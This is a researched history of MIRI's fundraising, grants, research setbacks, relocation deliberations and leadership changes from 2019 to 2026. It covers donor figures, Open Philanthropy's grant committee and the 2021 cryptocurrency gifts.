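In December 2019, Bourgon asked for $1 million towards a 2020 budget that he estimated at $6.8 million, within a range of $6.4 million to $7.4 million. MIRI received $601,120, about a fifth of it in a single minute on Giving Tuesday, when supporters got up early to donate before Facebook's matching funds ran out. In MIRI's review of the campaign, Ó Riain suggested eight possible causes for the shortfall and said he did not know how much each had mattered.

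Besides nondisclosure, he mentioned the low price of ether and changes to US tax law in 2018, which had led some supporters to change the size or timing of their gifts. MIRI had also taken part in only one matching campaign of the kind that brings in extra money, down from three the year before. Some donors may have thought another dollar would do less good at MIRI because it had grown so much. Others had once taken well-paid jobs to donate more, and had since switched to working directly on the problems they cared about. MIRI had also encouraged supporters to give sooner rather than later, which may have shifted some gifts into 2017 and 2018. The last possibility was chance, since one to four large donors strongly affected each year's total. In 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000, and only two gifts were above $50,000.

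Cryptocurrency supplied very little of the money in the 2018 fundraiser, so the price of ether explains much of the fall from 2017 to 2018 but hardly any of the fall from 2018 to 2019. Matching supplied roughly $350,000 in 2018, and the total fell by about the same amount the next year. Facebook still matched $45,915 in 2019, but the loss of the other matching campaigns could account for most of that year's fall.

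Nondisclosure fits the timing less well, because MIRI announced the policy just before the 2018 fundraiser, which still raised about $950,000. Donors may have waited a year for results and then lost patience. The complaints Ó Riain heard show that the policy lost MIRI some support, but there is no good reason to think it was the main cause.

The shortfall did little immediate damage. The missing $400,000 would have covered about three weeks of spending at the rate Bourgon estimated, and MIRI put its runway at 1.2 to 1.4 years at the start of 2020. That estimate was slightly too high because Bourgon had counted on a $600,000 grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on threats to human survival, and MIRI received only $300,000.

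### Open Philanthropy's larger share

Grants from institutions soon more than made up the difference. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy increased the two-year grant it had awarded MIRI that February. In 2020 it gave MIRI $7,703,750 over two years, MIRI's largest grant up to then. According to the announcement by MIRI (2020), this grant and the roughly $1.06 million still to come from the 2019 grant amounted to $4.38 million a year, about 60 percent of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy had previously preferred not to pay more than half of an organisation's budget. Bourgon could now plan two years ahead with much more confidence, but MIRI depended far more on a single funder.

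A committee of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisers set the size of both grants. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the method. Members read material from several charities, met to discuss them, and then each decided how to divide a fixed budget between them, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the answers to leave room for individual judgement. If three members wanted to give a charity $2 million, $3 million and $7 million, it would receive $4 million, although two of the three wanted to give less. Under a majority vote, the most enthusiastic member might have had no effect on the amount.

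Open Philanthropy introduced the committee because it was unsure how large such grants should be and thought it was not overseeing these charities as well as it should. It also warned that individual donors sometimes believed it had investigated the charities more deeply than it had. Donors who could not judge MIRI's secret research might have hoped that Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, had done so for them. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic case for and against the 2020 grant much as it had before, and it published no new assessment of the research. It did not say whether the committee had seen any of MIRI's unpublished results.

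MIRI's announcement originally credited $1.46 million of the grant to Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Delo had agreed to provide money for Open Philanthropy to give away, initially around $5 million a year (Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, 2019). After prosecutors charged Delo, Open Philanthropy abandoned the plan. It never received any of his money, and its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, paid for the whole grant. MIRI received the same amount and corrected its announcement.

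### The end of the projects

In December, MIRI (2020) published Bourgon's report on the year. In it, Soares wrote that the search for an alternative to gradient descent, the project he had been most excited about, had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some colleagues still hoped to rescue the project.

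Two years earlier Soares had predicted that nondisclosure would make MIRI's research significantly faster. The research might have gone even more slowly in public, so its failure does not prove him wrong. But outside critics might have noticed any flaws in the theory sooner, and researchers elsewhere could learn almost nothing from the failure because MIRI had published so little.

The annual reports had given donors some warning. Soares and Bourgon had admitted each year that progress was slower than they wanted, and Soares sounded more disappointed in 2019 than Bourgon had about 2018. But their forecast was misleading. In December 2019 Soares expected exciting results reasonably soon, and Bourgon was asking for money to hire more people. A year later, some of the staff who had worked on the projects were leaving MIRI, while others tried to save parts of the work or moved to new experiments.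 MIRI's leaders had no settled plan to replace the projects and remained pessimistic about most of the approaches other organisations were pursuing.

MIRI considered Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism its most interesting public work of the year. Cartesian frames are a new way to describe the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with an agent that may not have the true explanation of the world among the possibilities it considers. Both belonged to the older, mathematical style of research, for which MIRI had been hiring slowly.

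Bourgon expected 2020 spending to be slightly above $7.4 million, just over the top of his range. He attributed most of the excess to the cost of moving staff and protecting them during the pandemic. He forecast spending of between $6 million and $7.5 million for 2021, a wide range because MIRI might change its strategy.

So far that year, MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $1.1 million from everyone else. The two grantmakers had supplied more than four-fifths of the money, whereas grants had made up only about a tenth of MIRI's revenue in 2015. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter because it already had so much support and its research plans were unsettled. Bourgon told donors that MIRI would make its case to them when the plans were more solid.

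## The relocation debate, the 2021 gifts and the end of the COO years

Many of MIRI's researchers had been living outside Berkeley for nine months when its leaders gave up on their main research project in December 2020. At the start of the pandemic in March, MIRI had moved most of its operations to more rural areas, where groups of researchers quarantined, lived and worked together. Bourgon acquired a rural residence for all staff who wanted to avoid cities and got it running smoothly. When MIRI announced Bourgon's promotion in 2023, Soares listed this among his achievements.

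The arrangement was expensive. MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020, its highest annual total from 2019 to 2024 according to MIRI (2025). Bourgon had blamed the pandemic for most of an expected overspend of about $600,000, so the measures probably cost at least $300,000, and more if MIRI was saving money elsewhere, such as on travel and events.

In MIRI's review of 2020, Bourgon wrote that many of the researchers in the rural groups had found surprisingly large benefits in living somewhere quiet with several colleagues. They felt they got feedback on ideas sooner, ran more experiments on the questions that mattered most to their plans, and changed direction more readily. The biggest change of direction was dropping the 2017 projects. Bourgon compared the atmosphere to that of small research retreats, which had often produced an unusual number of good conversations. He accepted that retreats are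 lively partly because they are new and short, but he suspected that MIRI could create a workplace like this every day.

The researchers judged their own productivity, in a year when there was little else to do. They also could not tell how much of the benefit came from the countryside and how much from living with colleagues, which they could have done in the Bay Area.

### Whether to leave the Bay Area

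MIRI's staff had been considering a move away from the San Francisco Bay Area for several years. In autumn 2020, one of them wrote online that MIRI was very seriously considering it. The main candidates were the Toronto area, New Hampshire and other parts of the northeastern United States. The employee added that MIRI might still stay, but that people should not choose where to live on the assumption that it would.

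Leaving Berkeley would have taken MIRI away from the largest centre of the rationalist community, a social movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking and the online forum LessWrong. Another MIRI employee, speaking personally, estimated that at least 400 rationalists lived in the Bay Area and argued that MIRI should stay near them because it needed the community for recruitment and exchanging ideas. Of all the rationalists the employee and some housemates knew, they could think of only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. The employee suggested that researchers who wanted quiet could move to a suburb within easy reach of Berkeley.

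Some of the arguments for leaving were about rare disasters, such as a nuclear attack or a sudden rise in political violence. The employee who wanted to stay thought a car and a passport were enough protection against political violence, and pointed out that rural America is often politically polarised and has many gun owners. A former MIRI employee worried more about wasting an opportunity, since the pandemic had already scattered people and a joint move might be harder to organise later if the Bay Area slowly became more hostile.

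Bourgon made a similar point in December, when he told donors that MIRI was considering leaving Berkeley. Many of the staff had already moved that year, so moving again would be easier than usual. He also mentioned the housing crisis and "other governance failures", the local culture, and the risk that conditions would get worse. He gave particular weight to whether researchers expected to feel comfortable in a place, since he thought this would help their work, and it was increasingly a reason to move. He named no destinations and did not discuss how a move might affect recruitment.

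By April 2021 the blogger Scott Alexander had put the chance that MIRI would relocate at 60 percent, divided equally between Washington State, New England and everywhere else, according to his *Grading My 2021 Predictions*.

In May, Rob Bensinger, who led MIRI's communications, asked the public for advice in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* (2021). He wrote that MIRI was moving "with high probability" and would probably choose a place within six weeks. Blake Borgeson, the board member who led the search, had done most of the work with Alex Vermeer. They wanted a campus of at least 20 acres, ideally 50 or more, with permission to build. It had to be quiet enough for long walks but close enough to a town for restaurants and company. Such properties were very rare, and MIRI could not find one for sale around Madison, Wisconsin, for example. After hundreds of hours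 of searching, it had a list of 30 promising areas and five favourites.

| Place | Attractions | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bellingham, Washington | Forest site with walking trails; lively small city; homes at about 40 percent of Berkeley's price per square foot | Cloudy winters; few jobs outside the service industry |
| Peekskill, New York | Site that needed less building work; 65–75 minutes from New York City by train | Lyme disease; higher state taxes; fewer restaurants and activities |
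| Southern New Hampshire, Austin and Reno | Areas MIRI especially liked | No suitable campus found |

Bensinger thought MIRI had a 50 percent chance of moving to Bellingham, Peekskill or somewhere similar, and a 50 percent chance of giving up on a campus and moving to offices in a city like Reno.

He had listed recruitment and jobs for partners among MIRI's criteria, but several readers thought the two leading locations did badly on both. An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, warned that their distance from major cities could seriously hurt hiring, which was arguably the most important thing MIRI had to do well. People with working partners would be the hardest to attract. Some staff could live in New York City and take the train to Peekskill, but people who had lived in similar towns said that an hour's train ride usually meant about two hours door to door. One person who expected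 to move with MIRI had severe seasonal depression and estimated a 40 percent chance of giving up on living near Seattle after a year or two.

Another reader suggested buying land in the hills just east of Berkeley, where plots of 16 to 30 acres were for sale for about $1 million. This was probably the best alternative, because it would have given the researchers quiet and room to build, and nobody would have had to leave their friends or find their partner a new job.

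On 28 June, Bourgon announced that MIRI would stay in the Bay Area unless a new reason to leave came up. MIRI was unsure of its strategy, and he did not want it to pay the large cost of moving based on a guess about what it would look like in two or five years. It would put less emphasis on working from Berkeley over the next year, and he expected some staff to live elsewhere. MIRI had also become more worried about isolation and dark winters in Bellingham, and about the Peekskill area's rate of Lyme disease, one of the highest in the country.

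Borgeson's main reason was good but not new. Bourgon had told donors in the same December report that made the case for moving that MIRI was looking for a new strategy. MIRI could have settled its strategy first and avoided much of the search for a new location. Still, staying looks right in hindsight, because within two years MIRI had chosen a strategy for which a secluded research campus would have been of little use.

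### The gifts of May 2021

MIRI could probably have afforded to move. In May 2021, while still searching, it announced two gifts worth almost $20 million in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The larger was 3,001 MKR from the anonymous investor who had given $1.01 million in ether in 2017. MKR tokens carry votes on the running of MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829, or about $5,196 each. The investor became MIRI's largest supporter, ahead of Open Philanthropy, which had granted it nearly $15 million since 2016. Buterin's gift, a surprise, was 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159.

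Bourgon had forecast spending of $6 million to $7.5 million for 2021. At that rate the two gifts together would have covered between two years and eight months and three years and four months. But the anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the larger gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million only from 2025. If MIRI had spent $6.75 million every year, the middle of Bourgon's range, and used Buterin's gift first, the money would have gone as follows:

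- In 2021, the two gifts would have paid for slightly more than the whole year.
- In 2022, 2023 and 2024, the anonymous gift would have paid for 37 percent of each year.
- In 2025, the rest of it would have paid for about ten months.

By selling the MKR immediately, MIRI avoided a serious risk. A nonprofit that pays salaries in dollars but keeps its savings in one cryptocurrency can lose most of those savings in a few weeks. If MIRI had kept the tokens and the price had halved, it would have lost $7.8 million, more than it expected to spend in a year. It gave up the chance of a profit, but because it had no settled plans for extra money, a large loss would have hurt it more than an equal gain would have helped. It later kept most of its reserves in a broad range of American and foreign stocks and bonds, according to MIRI (2024).

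The yearly limit on spending the gift also made it harder for MIRI to repeat what it did after the windfalls of 2017, when it nearly tripled its spending in two years and took on a payroll that its 2019 donations did not cover. MIRI could still have spent its other reserves faster. The gift provided $2.5 million a year that did not depend on the price of ether or on Open Philanthropy's next decision. But MIRI had less protection in an emergency than its bank balance suggested, because at least $13.1 million of the gift was still restricted at the end of 2021. If all its other income had stopped, MIRI would have needed about $4.25 million a year from its other reserves to keep spending at the same rate.

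MIRI did not say who had agreed the terms or handled the sale. Bourgon managed the finances, so he was probably involved in both.

The money came while MIRI still had no firm plans to present to donors. Over the next two years MIRI scaled back its alignment research, and its spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022. It also helped set up a co-working space for other AI safety organisations, including Redwood Research.

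### From chief operating officer to chief executive

MIRI tried Bourgon out as chief executive from February 2023 and made the appointment official in June. Gretta Duleba, the new communications manager, announced it in October in a post that Bourgon and Bensinger helped write. Soares became president and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. Bourgon did not take Soares's old title of executive director because he was not on the board, and MIRI prefers to reserve the word "director" for board members.

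Duleba wrote that the change was partly meant to reflect "long-standing realities", and Soares called it in large part "an enshrinement of the status quo". Both said that Bourgon had handled much of MIRI's day-to-day running for many years. Bourgon helped with the announcement, which is a reason for some caution, but Soares had described much the same division of work when he promoted Bourgon in 2016.

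Even so, Duleba wrote that Bourgon was taking on much more authority to make decisions and steer the organisation as chief executive. Strategy had been mainly Soares's job. Duleba explained that Yudkowsky was becoming chair because his views already carried so much weight in setting MIRI's direction. The three men disagreed about which research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a separate budget for technical research.

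Bourgon, who had earlier delegated too little, had by then handed over much of his old job. Vermeer, who succeeded him as COO, had been running the operations team for some time. Jimmy Rintjema, the new chief financial officer, had gradually taken over more of the finances and human resources since joining in 2015.

Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. Growing public awareness of AI had since created political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed than he was to use them. MIRI had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and under Bourgon it prioritized persuading governments and the public that the world should stop building smarter-than-human AI.

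### The next fundraiser

MIRI held no fundraisers from 2020 to 2024. It had planned one for 2024, but it spent less than expected that year and its investments did well. MIRI expected to end the year with $16 million, enough to cover just over two years of spending, which had been a long-term goal in 2016.

The reserves then shrank quickly. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to have $10 million left at the end of the year. Its middle estimate of 2026 spending was $8 million, so it needed another $6 million for a two-year reserve, and it made that the target of its December fundraiser. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million. MIRI warned that it did not know how many of its past donors would support its new work.

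Donors gave $1,802,437, and the match brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57 percent of the target. MIRI described this as its best fundraising result ever, but that was only because of the match. In the 2017 fundraiser, donors gave about $2.2 million, not counting the poker players' matching money. About 350 people gave in 2025, almost the same number as in 2017 and 2018. More than half were new, so MIRI had found support for its new strategy outside its existing donor base, but returning donors supplied 62 percent of the money.

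MIRI suggested that weak cryptocurrency prices might have kept some donors away. Its secrecy about research still bothered others. One reader of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a version of the appeal posted on a forum for people interested in effective charity, asked for a list of MIRI's recent outputs and budgets. The reader thought withholding most of its work might be reasonable when MIRI sought money from large private donors, but was a poor way to raise substantial sums from the public. By then much of MIRI's work was public, including a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares, so the complaint applied mainly to its earlier research.

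As in 2017 and 2021, much of the money came from a few large donors. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal. Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, one of Open Philanthropy's two main funders, gave $10 million directly. These two gifts made up almost four-fifths of the $16.3 million that MIRI received from the fundraiser and the donations that followed it. By June, MIRI reported that this money had roughly tripled its reserves. It had expected to spend much of 2026 on fundraising, but in early November none of the latest posts on its site announced a new appeal.
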